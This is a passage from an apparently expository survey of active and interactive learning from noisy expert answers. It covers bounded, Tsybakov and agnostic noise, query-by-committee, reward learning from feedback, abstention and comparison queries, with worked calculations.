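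To see what β does, suppose a yes/no question has η = 0.2 and structures with half of the total probability give the right answer. With β = 0.3, exp(−β) is 0.741. If the expert answers correctly, the weight of the structures that disagree shrinks from 0.5 to 0.370, and the total falls to 0.870. The target keeps its weight, so rescaling multiplies its probability by 1/0.870. If the expert answers wrongly, the total is again 0.870, but the target's weight is also multiplied by 0.741, so its probability is multiplied by 0.741/0.870, or 0.851.

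π(target) is the probability the learner assigns to the target. The proof uses the inverse, 1/π(target), which is large when the learner considers the target unlikely and equals 1 when the learner is certain of it. With β = 0.3, a right answer multiplies this inverse by 0.870 and a wrong one by 1.175. If 20% of answers are wrong, the average factor is 0.8 × 0.870 + 0.2 × 1.175 = 0.931, so the expected value of the inverse falls by about 7% with each answer.

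| β | Factor after a right answer | Factor after a wrong answer | Average factor for 1/π(target) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.870 | 1.175 | 0.931 |
| ln 2 ≈ 0.69 | 0.750 | 1.500 | 0.900 |
| ln 4 ≈ 1.39 | 0.625 | 2.500 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.568 | 4.195 | 1.293 |

The average of 1/π(target) falls fastest at β = ln 2. It doesn't change at β = ln 4, the exact Bayesian update for this error rate. A Bayesian learner still makes progress, because most sequences of answers bring 1/π(target) down towards 1. The average stays the same because a few unlucky sequences push 1/π(target) far up. At β = 2, one wrong answer raises the average more than four right ones lower it, and the average rises by 29%.

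### Why the target wins in the end

Dasgupta and Tosh turn this calculation into a general guarantee. Let γ be the total probability of the structures that agree with the target on the question the expert answers. If β is at most λ/2, the expected value of 1/π(target) falls by at least the fraction

βλ(1 − γ)/2.

In the worked example, λ = 0.6 and γ = 0.5, so the largest allowed β is 0.3. The guaranteed fall is 4.5%, and the actual fall is 6.9%.

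The factor 1 − γ is the share of probability on structures that are wrong about the question. When it is close to zero, the learner gains almost nothing from the answer. The learner might therefore keep improving on one part of the target while the expert never comments on another. A second assumption prevents this. Whenever a snapshot contains a mistake, the expert must respond to one of the mistaken atomic questions with at least some fixed probability, p₀. The response may itself be wrong, at the usual rate. This assumption holds automatically when each query contains one atomic question.

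The random draw in step 1 now proves useful. Call an atomic question settled if nearly all of the probability is on structures that answer it correctly. There is a reasonable chance that the structure on display gets every settled question right and at least one unsettled question wrong. Any mistake that the expert responds to is then one on which the learner still needs an answer. This reasoning gives a lower bound on the average value of 1 − γ:

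c · π(target)² · (1 − π(target))²,

where c is a positive constant that depends on p₀, on the size of the snapshots and on how rarely the learner considers the least likely query.

Together, the two bounds imply that 1/π(target) is a *supermartingale*, a random quantity whose expected next value is never higher than its present one. By a standard theorem, a positive supermartingale converges to a finite limit with probability 1, so the target's probability settles at some value above zero. If that value were 0.7, both bounds would stay above fixed positive numbers, and 1/π(target) would be expected to fall by at least some fixed amount in every round. Over infinitely many rounds these expected falls would add up to infinity, which is impossible because 1/π(target) starts at a finite value and never drops below 1. The same argument excludes every limit except 1. For a finite set of structures,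 the learner therefore becomes certain of the target with probability 1.

This result concerns the limit and gives almost no information about speed. For five animals and queries of a single pair, all equally likely, the constant c from the proof is 1/1,600. When the target has probability one half, β = 0.3 and λ = 0.6, the guaranteed fall is less than four parts in a million per round. The real fall would normally be far larger, because the proof allows for the least favourable arrangement of probabilities at every step.

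### The limit on β belongs to the proof

Tosh and Dasgupta (2018), in *Interactive Structure Learning with Structural Query-by-Committee*, the published version of the work, explain that if β is too large, the right answers don't make up in expectation for the damage that wrong answers do. This is true of 1/π(target), but even there λ/2 is smaller than β needs to be. For yes/no questions, the expected value of 1/π(target) falls whenever β is below ln((1 − η)/η), which is 1.39 in the worked example, where λ/2 is 0.3. For the expert with eleven possible answers, λ/2 is 0.005, but any β below ln(0.10/0.09), about 0.105, would work.

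A larger β doesn't necessarily lead the learner astray either. Suppose only two structures remain, the target and one rival, and the learner asks yes/no questions on which they differ. Each right answer adds β to the logarithm of the odds in favour of the target, and each wrong answer subtracts β. The expected gain per question is

β(1 − η) − βη = βλ,

which is positive for every β. If the errors are independent, the law of large numbers carries the log-odds to infinity, and the target's probability tends to 1 whether β is 0.3 or 2.

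The average of 1/π(target) can still rise, because rare runs of wrong answers dominate it. At η = 0.2, three answers in a row are wrong 0.8% of the time. Starting from even odds, such a run leaves the odds against the target at 403 to 1 with β = 2, but only about 2.5 to 1 with β = 0.3. A large β makes the learner overconfident in the short run, but it doesn't change which of two structures is more probable, since that depends only on whether right answers outnumber wrong ones.

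The same calculation shows why the 0-1 condition is the natural one for this update. When a question has many possible answers, an answer that matches neither structure leaves the odds between them unchanged, so the expected gain is β times the difference between the probability of the right answer and that of the rival's answer. Under the condition, this gain is at least βλ, so the target gains on each rival, on average, on every question where their answers differ.

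With many structures, the learner must also keep asking such questions. The lower bound on 1 − γ becomes very weak when the target's probability is small, so the proof must ensure that this probability doesn't collapse after a run of bad luck. Keeping β below λ/2 ensures this. The proof doesn't show that learning fails above λ/2, and nothing in the two-structure case suggests a threshold there.

### How long it takes

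To bound the number of rounds, Dasgupta and Tosh add a stronger assumption about the questions. The *shrinkage* of an atomic question is the smallest total probability that any answer to it can contradict. For a yes/no question it is at most 1/2, when the structures are evenly split. Suppose that the average shrinkage of the chosen queries stays at or above some value s until the target's probability passes a threshold such as 1/2. Suppose also that the expert's choice of what to comment on is, on average, no less informative than a random choice from the snapshot. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the number of rounds needed to pass the threshold is at most

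(4/(βλs)) · max{ ln(1/π₀), (8e^β/(βλs)) · ln(1/δ) },

where π₀ is the target's prior probability and β is again at most λ/2.

With 1,024 equally probable structures, λ = 0.6, β = 0.3, δ = 0.01 and questions that always split the structures perfectly (s = 1/2), the first term in the braces leads to 308 rounds and the second to about 24,600. The bound is the larger of the two, about 24,600 rounds. If the error rate were fixed at 0.2 and the learner knew it, the bound of Dereniowski and colleagues for a search among 1,024 candidates would be about 63 questions on average.

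Much of this gap probably comes from the analysis rather than the method. With β = λ/2, the term for high confidence grows roughly as 1/λ⁴, so halving the margin makes it about sixteen times larger. Majority voting needs only four times as many answers when the margin halves. Dasgupta and Tosh expect that a more careful argument would reduce the dependence on λ, β and s.

The bound is also useful only if s doesn't decrease as the learner approaches the target. For some simple families of structures, s stays constant. One example is a grouping that splits items in two by a threshold on one of several features, when the expert answers without error. Dasgupta and Tosh give 1/3 as a lower bound on the shrinkage in this case, but their derivation drops a factor of one half. With a single feature, the exact value is 5/16, which is slightly less than 1/3 but still doesn't decrease as learning goes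 on. For most families, nobody has managed to calculate such a quantity.

### What the experiments tested

The experiments provide more evidence about the choice of queries than about tolerance of errors, because the expert's corrections were always right. Dasgupta and Tosh ran three grouping tasks with a program as the expert and the data's known labels as the target. The data were measurements of wines and iris flowers, and 150 images of the handwritten digits 0, 1 and 2. The learner showed the program ten items at a time and received one randomly chosen correction.

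The method came close to the target grouping after relatively few corrections, and feedback on random pairs helped less. On the iris data it found the target even though the prior gave much more weight to other groupings. In a test on the full set of handwritten digits, again with true labels, 1,250 chosen labels gave the same accuracy as 2,500 random ones.

Dasgupta and Tosh added noise only in simulations with linear classifiers, which divide examples by a straight boundary. The simulated expert reversed each yes/no answer with a fixed probability, and they tried several noise levels and values of β. A large β worked well when errors were rare, and a smaller one worked well when they were common. Choosing queries worked better than picking them at random at every noise level they tried.

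These simulations test only the easiest case that the 0-1 condition allows, the coin-flip model, in which answers are reversed at a fixed rate. Instead of the update described above, the learner used a version based on squared error, which relies on a different noise assumption. It did so because probabilities based on counting mistakes are often too hard to sample from, as Tosh and Dasgupta acknowledge. Only the proof supports the 0-1 update when error rates vary from question to question.

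### When greater accuracy costs no extra questions

A fixed margin also means that the learner doesn't need to know exactly how often the expert would say "yes". If the right answer to every yes/no question is more likely than the wrong one by at least λ, an estimate within λ/2 of the true probability of "yes" falls on the correct side of one half, which is enough to identify the right answer.

Kong and Yang (2022), in *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning*, use this in reinforcement learning. In that setting a program, the agent, learns to act in a series of situations, or *states*, to collect as much reward as possible. Kong and Yang let a human specify which actions deserve a reward by calling single actions good or bad, as when someone watches a robot attempt a backflip and says whether it succeeded. An atomic question names a state and an action.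 The target is the reward function, which gives 1 to good actions and 0 to bad ones.

The agent first explores without rewards and collects a pool of state-action pairs. The learner then chooses which pairs to show the expert. At each step, it considers all the models of the expert's behaviour that roughly agree on the pairs chosen so far, and adds the pair on which two such models can differ most. These choices don't depend on the expert's answers, so the expert can receive the whole list at once, whereas the committee method waits for each answer before choosing again. The learner uses the answers to estimate the probability that the expert would call each action good, and assigns a reward of 1 wherever the estimate exceeds one half.

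Up to logarithmic factors, the number of questions is at most of the order of

L · D²/λ²,

where L is the number of steps in one run of the task and D measures the complexity of the possible models of the expert. For a model that is linear in a set of features, D is roughly the number of features. The tolerated inaccuracy, ε, does not appear. By contrast, Kong and Yang note that standard reinforcement learning has to look up the reward a number of times that grows as 1/ε², so a result ten times as accurate requires a hundred times as many look-ups. Their own agent also needs more exploration as ε shrinks, again in proportion to 1/ε², but exploration takes none of the expert's time.

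The proof follows from the observation about estimates. After enough questions, the estimated probability is within λ/2 of the true one for every pair in the pool. If the expert calls a good action good at least 80% of the time, an estimate that is off by less than 0.3 is still above one half. Rounding each estimate to "good" or "bad" then removes the error, so with high probability the learner has the right reward for the entire pool.

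The bounded-noise assumption makes this possible. Kong and Yang also analyse a weaker assumption, Tsybakov noise, which lets the margin shrink to zero on a limited share of the questions. The learner can then no longer get from a rough estimate to an exact reward. It has to work with a smaller margin as ε shrinks, so that the doubtful questions it gets wrong are rare enough not to matter. Even in the most favourable case they consider, the upper bound on the number of questions grows as 1/ε⁴, so halving ε multiplies it by sixteen. A better method might need fewer questions.

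Bounded noise is sufficient only if the learner is also free to choose examples from the pool. Hutton, Melrod and Shao (2026), in *PAC Learning with Query Feedback*, study a learner that takes examples as they arrive at random and asks one yes/no question about each. Even though every answer is correct, the number of questions must grow at least in proportion to 1/ε.

Kong and Yang also assume more about the expert than Dasgupta and Tosh do. Error rates may differ between questions, but the expert's probability of saying "good" must follow a model from a family that the learner knows. This lets the learner use an answer about one action to draw conclusions about another, which it couldn't do if the error rates were unrelated.

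The second view also uses a different definition of the truth. An action is good exactly when the expert calls it good more than half the time, so the expert cannot be biased towards the wrong answer. If a careless judge usually approves failed backflips, then failed backflips are good under this definition, and a robot that learns to do them satisfies the theorem.

With more than two grades, Kong and Yang's condition no longer matches the 0-1 condition. They extend the method to scales such as bad, average and good, scored 0, 1/2 and 1, and take the grade nearest to the expert's mean score as the true one. If an expert says "good" 70% of the time and "bad" 30% of the time, the mean score is 0.7, so the learner records "average", a grade the expert never gave. Under the 0-1 condition, the answer would be "good", with a margin of 0.4.

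Kong and Yang tested the method in a small simulated task with two steps, 20 states and a five-feature linear model of the expert. With λ = 0.1, which allows error rates of up to 45%, the learner needed about 70 questions to come within 0.02 of the best possible result. A learner that picked questions at random from the same pool needed about 200. With 100 questions, the average shortfall fell as the margin λ grew, from 0.05 at λ = 0.04 to 0.02 at λ = 0.1 and 0.005 at λ = 0.2.

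The learner needed about 70 questions to come within 0.02 and about 150 to come within 0.01, so in practice greater accuracy took more questions. This is consistent with the theorem, which gives a number of questions after which every reward in the pool is right. For this task, L · D²/λ² is about 5,000 even before constants and logarithms. A learner with 70 or 150 answers is far below that number, and each further answer can still correct some of its mistakes. The saving appears only at accuracies for which other methods would need more questions than the theorem's fixed number.

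The simulation also shows how restrictive the condition is. Kong and Yang obtained a given margin by removing the states where the simulated expert was too close to fifty-fifty, but a real task includes those hard cases.

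## The third view: errors become more likely as the question gets harder

In the third view, the expert's error rate approaches one half as the right answer becomes harder to tell from the wrong one. This view includes the close calls that Kong and Yang removed from their simulation. The learner can still find the target, but it needs far more questions to reach high accuracy.

### Why close calls are hard to rule out

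An expert looks at a row of paint samples that runs from white to black and says whether each one is dark. The expert almost never calls the first sample dark and almost always calls the last one dark. If the probability of "dark" changes smoothly along the row, it must equal one half somewhere, and the samples near that point have margins close to zero. The 0-1 condition holds only if the probability jumps from below one half to above it.

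*Optimal Learning Under Tsybakov Noise* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) gives blurry images and ambiguous text as examples of items that are much harder to label than others. It makes the same point about logistic regression, a common statistical model in which each example has a score and the probability of "yes" is 1/(1 + exp(−score)). In this model, the 0-1 condition requires that no example has a score near zero, which excludes many natural datasets.

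A learner's questions can also get harder as it learns. Chen, Liu and Wang (2021), in *Active Learning for Contextual Search with Binary Feedback*, consider a laboratory that wants to find the right dose of radiation for each kind of patient. It tries a dose and observes only whether the dose was too high or too low. As its estimates improve, it tries doses closer to the right ones, and the chance of a wrong answer gets closer to one half.

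Any real task arguably has a finite number of questions. Unless one of them is an exact tie, the smallest margin is above zero, so the 0-1 condition holds for some λ. But that λ may be too small to be useful. If a single question has an error rate of 49.5%, λ can be at most 0.01, and Hoeffding's bound then requires about 92,000 answers to every question. A better assumption would not let one hard question determine how many answers all the others need.

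### Two descriptions of difficulty

*Tsybakov noise* limits how many questions may be hard. There must be constants C and k such that, for every t above zero,

P(margin ≤ t) ≤ C · tᵏ,

where the probability is over questions drawn from a stated distribution. The right answer must still be the more likely one. With C = 1 and k = 1, at most 10% of questions may have a margin of 0.1 or less, and at most 1% a margin of 0.01 or less. With k = 3, these shares fall to 0.1% and one in a million. At k = 0 the condition allows everything, and as k grows it approaches the 0-1 condition.

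According to *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (2014), Mammen and Tsybakov introduced a slightly stronger form of the condition in 1999, and Tsybakov gave it its present form in 2004. Statisticians and learning theorists have since used it widely to work out how many examples passive and active learners need.

The *Bradley–Terry model* gives a formula for the error rate of each comparison. Every item has a value v, and the expert prefers A to B with probability

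1/(1 + exp(−(v_A − v_B))).

If the two values are equal, the expert chooses at random. The expert picks the better item 73% of the time when the gap is 1 and 95% of the time when it is 3. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the model in 1952 for experiments in which judges compare items in pairs. Chess organisations rate players with a closely related formula, and AI developers use the model to train systems on people's preferences.

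The two descriptions often agree. Under Bradley–Terry, a comparison's margin is about half the value gap when the gap is small. If the gaps are spread fairly evenly near zero, the share of comparisons with a margin below t is therefore proportional to t, which is Tsybakov noise with k = 1.

However, Bradley–Terry assumes much more, because it requires two comparisons with the same gap to have the same error rate, even if one is between two similar films and the other is between a comedy and a documentary. *Improved Algorithms for Efficient Active Learning Halfspaces with Massart and Tsybakov Noise* (Zhang and Li, 2021) calls assumptions of this kind relatively strong for the same reason. Tsybakov noise allows hard questions to occur anywhere, as long as they are rare.

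### The cost of locating a threshold

The simplest example is a threshold on a line, such as the point where paint becomes dark. Under the 0-1 condition, the number of questions needed to locate it to within a distance r grows like log(1/r). If the expert errs 10% of the time everywhere, each halving of r adds about 1.9 questions, so making the result ten times as precise takes only about six more.

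Suppose the expert is right with probability one half plus the distance to the threshold. At distance 0.01, the expert is right 51% of the time and wrong 49% of the time, a margin of 0.02. Hoeffding's bound gives 2 ln(100)/0.02², or about 23,000 repeats of that question for 99% confidence. The true requirement is nearer 13,500, which is still impractical. By the same bound, a question at distance 0.16 needs only 90 repeats, so the last few steps of the search account for nearly all of the repeats.

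Chen, Liu and Wang note that the number of questions can be proportional to log(1/ε) only if the answers are always right or meet the 0-1 condition, which rules this out for the dosage problem. Their learner, which can skip patients it would learn little from, needs about 1/ε² questions to estimate every patient's dose to within ε. A learner that can't skip patients or adapt the dose it tries needs at least about 1/ε³. Active learning still reduces the number of questions, but by much less than under the 0-1 condition.

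These figures measure how precisely the learner locates the threshold. Most theorems use the *excess error* instead, which is how much more often the learner's classifier disagrees with the expert's answers than the target does. Suppose the items lie evenly along a line of length 1 and the learner misplaces the threshold by r. An item at distance x from the threshold adds only its margin, 2x, to the excess error, because the expert often answers wrongly there too. Adding up these margins from 0 to r gives r², so an error of 0.01 in the threshold raises the disagreement rate by only 0.0001. To bring the excess error down to ε, the learner needs to ask about items roughly √ε from the threshold, which takes about 2.3/ε repeats by Hoeffding's bound. The number of repeats now grows as 1/ε rather than 1/r², which is still far faster than logarithmic growth.

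### Question counts for linear classifiers

Researchers have worked out such counts most fully for *linear classifiers*, which add up weighted features of an example and answer "yes" if the total is above some level. With two features, the boundary between the "yes" and "no" examples is a straight line. The counts below assume d features, a boundary through the centre of the data, and examples spread smoothly, without dense clumps.

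Under the 0-1 condition, an active learner needs about d/λ² questions multiplied by a power of log(1/ε), and no method can do much better. A passive learner needs about d/(λε). Under Tsybakov noise, the best active methods need about

d · (1/ε)^(2/(1+k))

questions, while a passive learner needs about d · (1/ε)^((2+k)/(1+k)). The threshold example has k = 1, and the active formula gives the same 1/ε growth. At k = 0, both formulas give 1/ε². As *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) notes, no active method can then outperform a passive one.

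The difference between the two conditions comes from where an active learner asks its questions. A typical method asks only about examples in a narrow band around its current dividing line, then moves the line and narrows the band. Awasthi, Balcan and colleagues (2015), in *Efficient Learning of Linear Separators under Bounded Noise*, observed that under the 0-1 condition the error rate inside the band cannot exceed the general bound. Each round therefore needs about the same number of questions. In Zhang and Li's method, each round also cuts the guaranteed distance to the target by a factor of four, so only about log(1/ε) rounds are necessary. Under Tsybakov noise, the band may contain the hardest questions. If the margin shrinks as examples get closer to the line, each narrower band requires more questions than the one before.

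For about twenty years, the number of labeled examples that passive learning needs was known only to within a logarithmic factor. Hanneke and colleagues removed that factor with a method that divides the examples into regions by noise level, so that the noise within each region nearly meets the 0-1 condition. Their result covers any family of yes/no classifiers of finite complexity, not just linear ones.

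### What computers can find in a reasonable time

A learner may have enough answers to identify the target and still be unable to compute it. The methods with the best active counts search for the classifier that disagrees with the fewest answers. That problem is NP-hard in general, so nobody expects a fast method for all cases. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Efficient Active Learning Halfspaces with Tsybakov Noise*, compare these counts with those of efficient methods. The table combines their comparison with their own earlier results. It omits factors that do not depend on ε, and it omits logarithms except in the active 0-1 counts.

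| Noise condition | Passive, any method | Active, any method | Active, efficient method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0-1 condition | 1/ε | a power of log(1/ε) | a power of log(1/ε) |
| Tsybakov, k = 3 | (1/ε)^1.25 | (1/ε)^0.5 | 1/ε |
| Tsybakov, k = 1 | (1/ε)^1.5 | 1/ε | (1/ε)^10 |

At k = 1 and ε = 0.1, the last entry is ten billion, so the guarantee has no practical value. Zhang and Li reduce the exponent at k = 1 from 10 to 2 if the margin grows at a known rate with distance from the dividing line, as in the threshold example. An efficient learner therefore benefits greatly from knowing where the hard questions are as well as how many there are. Hanneke and colleagues left open whether any efficient method can match the best passive count under Tsybakov noise.

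Researchers took a long time to find efficient methods even under the 0-1 condition. An expert who meets it may make fewer mistakes than a coin-flip expert with the same maximum error rate, and this can make the computation harder. Errors that are equally likely on every example distort all the evidence equally, but an expert who is more accurate on some examples than on others can tilt simple methods towards the wrong line. Awasthi and colleagues proved that two popular methods fail for this reason. Their own method was the first efficient one to reach any desired accuracy, but their proof required an error rate below about two in a million.

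By 2021, Zhang and Li had an efficient active method that works for any maximum error rate below one half and needs nearly the fewest questions possible. It still requires smoothly spread data. Without an assumption about the data, efficient methods can only guarantee an error close to the maximum error rate, even if the best classifier errs much less often. *Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2022) proves that, if a standard problem in cryptography is hard, no efficient method can guarantee an error proportional to the best classifier's.

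Learning is easier when there is empty space between the examples and the dividing line. For that case, *A Near-optimal Algorithm for Learning Margin Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2025) gives an efficient method that needs nearly as few examples as any efficient method can. The subtitle of *Learning Noisy Halfspaces with a Margin* (2025), "Massart is No Harder than Random", summarizes the comparison with coin-flip errors.

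The position of the line also affects how long learning takes. Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues (2026), in *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise*, study data that follow a bell-shaped Gaussian distribution. If the line passes through the centre of the data, known methods run in time polynomial in d and 1/ε. If it may lie anywhere, the time grows roughly as d to the power log(1/ε), and a matching lower bound applies to a broad class of methods that use only averages over the examples.

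Diakonikolas and colleagues also add a test of the assumptions. Their method either rejects the data or returns a classifier with a certificate that its error is close to the best possible, and it seldom rejects data that meet the assumptions. Users usually have no way to check noise conditions, a serious weakness that this test addresses. The test scales poorly with d when the expert is unreliable, because the exponent on d grows roughly as 1/λ².

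### Whether close calls matter

Still, a learner has little reason to work out which of two almost equally good items is better, because choosing the worse one does little harm. The Bradley–Terry model lets us calculate how little.

Suppose the learner asks the expert to compare two items once and trusts the answer. If the value gap is g, the expert chooses the worse item with probability 1/(1 + exp(g)), and the mistake costs g. The expected loss is

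g/(1 + exp(g)),

which is small when g is small, because little is at stake, and small when g is large, because the expert is rarely wrong. It peaks at about 0.28, at a gap of 1.28.

| Value gap | Chance of error | Expected loss from trusting one answer | Answers for 99% confidence (Hoeffding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.475 | 0.05 | 3,691 |
| 0.5 | 0.378 | 0.19 | 154 |
| 1.28 | 0.218 | 0.28 | 29 |
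| 3 | 0.047 | 0.14 | 12 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.03 | 10 |

A second opinion is therefore most useful on moderately hard comparisons, where the expert errs about a fifth of the time. Settling the comparison in the first row would take thousands of answers and gain almost nothing.

The figure of 0.28 is in the model's own units, in which a gap of 1 means the expert prefers the better item 73% of the time. A careless expert might need a gap ten times as large to be equally reliable, and the largest expected loss, measured on the same scale of value, would also be ten times as large. The bound applies to one comparison, so a learner that makes a thousand decisions this way could have an expected total loss of up to 280 units.

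A more basic objection is that a hard question can still be important. In the Bradley–Terry model, difficulty and stakes both depend on the same value gap. But a harmless mushroom and a deadly one may look almost alike, and a doctor may be close to guessing whether a faint shadow on a scan is a tumour. Excess error has the same limitation, since it counts a mistake for less when the expert often makes it too. The reply works well for matters of taste, where the learner wants to know the expert's preference, but it is much weaker where the right answer is a fact that the expert has trouble seeing.

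### From right and wrong answers to scores

The version of structural query-by-committee that counts wrong answers needs a fixed margin. Dasgupta and Tosh also give a version that can work without one, in which each structure answers an atomic question with a numerical score z. A loss function ℓ(z, y) measures how badly the score fits the expert's answer y, and the learner multiplies each structure's probability by exp(−βℓ(z, y)). The learner favours questions on which the structures' scores vary widely, because two scores can differ slightly without any real disagreement.

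If the structures are linear and the loss is convex (its graph curves upwards like a bowl), the learner can also draw random structures efficiently.

The new noise condition concerns L(z, a), the average loss of score z over the answers that the expert might give to question a. Let z* be the target's score. For some λ above zero, every question a and every score z must satisfy

L(z, a) − L(z*, a) ≥ λ(z − z*)².

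The target's score must therefore have the smallest average loss on each atomic question, and the excess loss of any other score must grow at least as fast as the square of its distance from the target's score.

For yes/no answers coded as 0 and 1, with the 0-1 loss, this condition is the same as the 0-1 condition. The left side is the margin, and the squared distance between the two answers is 1, so the margin must be at least λ.

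With squared loss, ℓ(z, y) = (y − z)², and answers coded as 1 for "yes" and −1 for "no", the best score is the average answer. If the expert says "yes" 70% of the time, the average is 0.4. A score of 1 has an average loss of 1.2, against 0.84 for a score of 0.4, and the difference of 0.36 is the squared distance between the two scores. The same holds for every mixture of answers, so λ = 1 however noisy the expert is. Even a question on which the expert is equally likely to say "yes" or "no" is acceptable, as long as the target gives it a score of 0.

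Logistic loss, ln(1 + exp(−yz)), leads to the Bradley–Terry model. Its best score is the logarithm of the odds of "yes", or about 0.85 for an expert who says "yes" 70% of the time. When the question is whether A is better than B and the expert follows Bradley–Terry, these log-odds equal the value gap. A target that assigns every item its true value therefore meets the condition, even on close calls. But the constant λ can be small. If scores run from −3 to 3, Dasgupta and Tosh's formula gives about 0.004. A direct calculation from the curvature of the loss gives about 0.023, so the first figure is small partly because of how they prove their result.

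Under this condition and the earlier assumption that the expert sometimes responds to mistakes, Dasgupta and Tosh prove that the learner becomes certain of the target with probability 1. As before, the set of structures must be finite and β small enough.

Dasgupta and Tosh nevertheless call the condition "useful but idealized". When the only possible scores are "yes" and "no", the target plausibly has the best score on every question. When scores are continuous, the target must predict exactly how often the expert will say "yes" to each question. A classifier could answer every question correctly and still fail the condition because it gives a score of 0.9 where the expert's answers average 0.4. Dasgupta and Tosh expect the condition to hold only approximately in practice, and their theorem does not cover approximate cases.

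Close calls also still take many answers to settle under this condition. With squared loss, each answer raises the log-odds of the target against a rival by β(z − z*)² on average. When the margin is small, a rival can favor the opposite answer with a score close to the target's, so each answer adds little. If the target gives a question a score of −0.01 and the rival gives it 0.01, the average gain is 0.0004β, which is 2,500 times smaller than for two scores that differ by 1.

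### Letting the learner abstain

If close calls take many labels to settle and matter little, the learner could decline to decide them. Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy (2021), in *Exponential Savings in Agnostic Active Learning through Abstention*, allow the final classifier to answer "don't know". A wrong answer has a loss of 1, a right answer has a loss of 0, and abstaining has a loss slightly below the average for a random guess, for example 0.49.

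The simplest case has a single item, to which the expert says "yes" with probability either ½ + ε or ½ − ε. A classifier that must answer needs about 1/ε² labels to tell which. If ε is below 0.01, the expert's labels disagree with even the right answer almost half the time, so abstaining carries a smaller average penalty than giving that answer. The learner can therefore abstain without asking the expert anything.

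For a threshold on a line, the number of labels falls from about 1/ε² to about log²(1/ε), without any assumption about the noise. The bound grows as the inverse square of the difference between one half and the penalty for abstaining, so a penalty of 0.49 adds a factor of 10,000. A lower penalty reduces the number of labels but tends to make the learner abstain more often. When the noise meets the 0-1 condition, the method seldom abstains.

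Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy's method is too slow to run in general. Zhu and Nowak (2022), in *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention*, give an efficient one, provided that the learner's family of models includes the true probability of "yes" for every example. For each new example, their learner computes a range of plausible values for that probability:

- If the whole range lies between 0.49 and 0.51, the learner abstains and does not ask.
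- If the whole range lies on one side of one half, it already knows the right answer and does not ask.
- Otherwise, it asks for the label.

The learner thus never asks questions just to narrow a range that is already within 0.01 of one half. A learner that asks whenever it is unsure of the right answer lacks this protection. Zhu and Nowak describe close calls as "harmless" in themselves, because either answer has almost the same average loss, but show that such a learner can keep asking about them. They construct tasks in which it asks so many questions about ties that its excess error stays at least proportional to 1/B after B questions, while their own learner reaches the desired accuracy with the same number of questions.

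The gain from abstaining in these theorems depends on a lenient comparison between a learner that may abstain and the best classifier that must always answer. If that classifier may abstain too, Zhu and Nowak show that the number of labels needed again grows as 1/ε², because the learner must then decide whether a question is just hard enough to justify abstaining. Someone must also handle the questions the learner leaves unanswered. In medical imaging, Zhu and Nowak suggest passing them to a human expert, which helps only if that expert knows more than the one who gave the labels.

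### Asking for comparisons instead of labels

The learner can also ask a different kind of question. *Noise-tolerant, Reliable Active Classification with Comparison Queries* (Hopkins, Kane and colleagues, 2020) describes a learner that sorts photographs of patients into healthy and ill. Besides asking for a label, the learner can ask which of two patients looks healthier.

Comparisons solve a problem that labels have even when the expert is always right. Suppose only one patient in a thousand is ill. A learner that asks for labels may need about a thousand of them before it meets a single case, and until then it knows very little about where the dividing line is. In comparisons, the position of the line cancels out. If a patient with features x has the score w·x − t, where w holds the weights and t is the level that separates the groups, then

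(w·x₁ − t) − (w·x₂ − t) = w·(x₁ − x₂).

The learner can therefore find the weights by comparing healthy patients with one another, and needs labels mainly to find t.

To handle errors, Hopkins and colleagues have the learner first use noisy comparisons to put a sample of examples into approximate order. The learner uses that order to select a small set whose labels and comparisons are very probably all correct. It then uses a linear program, a standard optimisation method, to work out which other labels must follow, and repeats the process on the remaining examples. With high probability, the resulting classifier makes no mistakes, although it may answer "don't know" on a small share of examples. Labels alone cannot always give this guarantee. For example, when points are spread evenly around a circle, no finite number of labels is enough, even from a perfect expert.

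People may also be better at comparing items than at judging them one at a time. Chen, Liu and Wang cite psychological studies in which people compared two things more reliably than they estimated a number. *Noise-Tolerant Interactive Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (2017) combines labels with comparisons for tasks where comparisons are easier, cheaper or less risky to obtain.

However, comparisons can also be hard when the two items are nearly equally good. Hopkins and colleagues extend Tsybakov noise to comparisons by letting the error rate approach one half as the two items become equally good. The learner can begin with pairs that differ widely in quality, but to refine its estimate of w it must eventually compare items that are nearly equal.

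More comparisons do not always help. *Active Learning with Label Comparisons* (2022) studies experts who say which of two labels suits an item better. In some cases, a learner that receives every comparison for each item needs as many items as one that receives only the best label. The analysis assumes that the expert can answer every question, an assumption that may fail when two labels fit equally well or badly.

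## The fourth view: errors follow no chance law

Chiffchaffs and willow warblers are birds that look almost identical. An expert who has never learned to tell them apart will call them the same species every time. The first three views exclude this kind of mistake because they require the right answer to be at least as likely as any wrong one. The fourth view drops that requirement and limits only the share of questions the expert gets wrong.

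A learner that assumes so little about the expert's errors is unlikely to fail because an assumption is false. But its guarantee is weaker, and choosing which questions to ask saves it fewer questions.

### Agnostic noise

Learning theorists call errors of this kind agnostic noise. The learner has a family of candidates, such as all linear classifiers, and the questions come from a stated distribution. Balcan and Hanneke (2011), in *Robust Interactive Learning*, assume only that some candidate h in the family satisfies

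P(h's answer ≠ expert's answer) ≤ α,

where α is below one half. The disagreements may be random slips or a fixed misunderstanding. They may also arise because the family is too simple. If the true boundary between "yes" and "no" is curved, even a faultless expert will sometimes disagree with every straight line.

Tsybakov noise with k = 0 comes close to this, since it puts no limit on the number of hard questions. However, as Hanneke and colleagues explain, it still requires the best possible classifier to belong to the learner's family, whereas agnostic noise does not.

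The learner now cannot tell the expert's mistakes from exceptions in the target. If five answers in a hundred fall on the wrong side of a line, the expert may have made five mistakes, or the target may bend there. In theorems about agnostic noise, the learner's goal is therefore only to find a result that disagrees with the expert's answers at most ε more often than the best candidate does, so at most α + ε of the time.

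This goal concerns agreement with the expert rather than with the truth, but for yes/no questions it also limits how often the learner can be wrong. Suppose the target disagrees with the expert on a share α of the questions, and the learner's result disagrees with the expert on a share α + ε. The result and the target can differ only where at least one of them disagrees with the expert, so they differ on at most 2α + ε of the questions. With α = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the learner may be wrong on up to 21% of questions.

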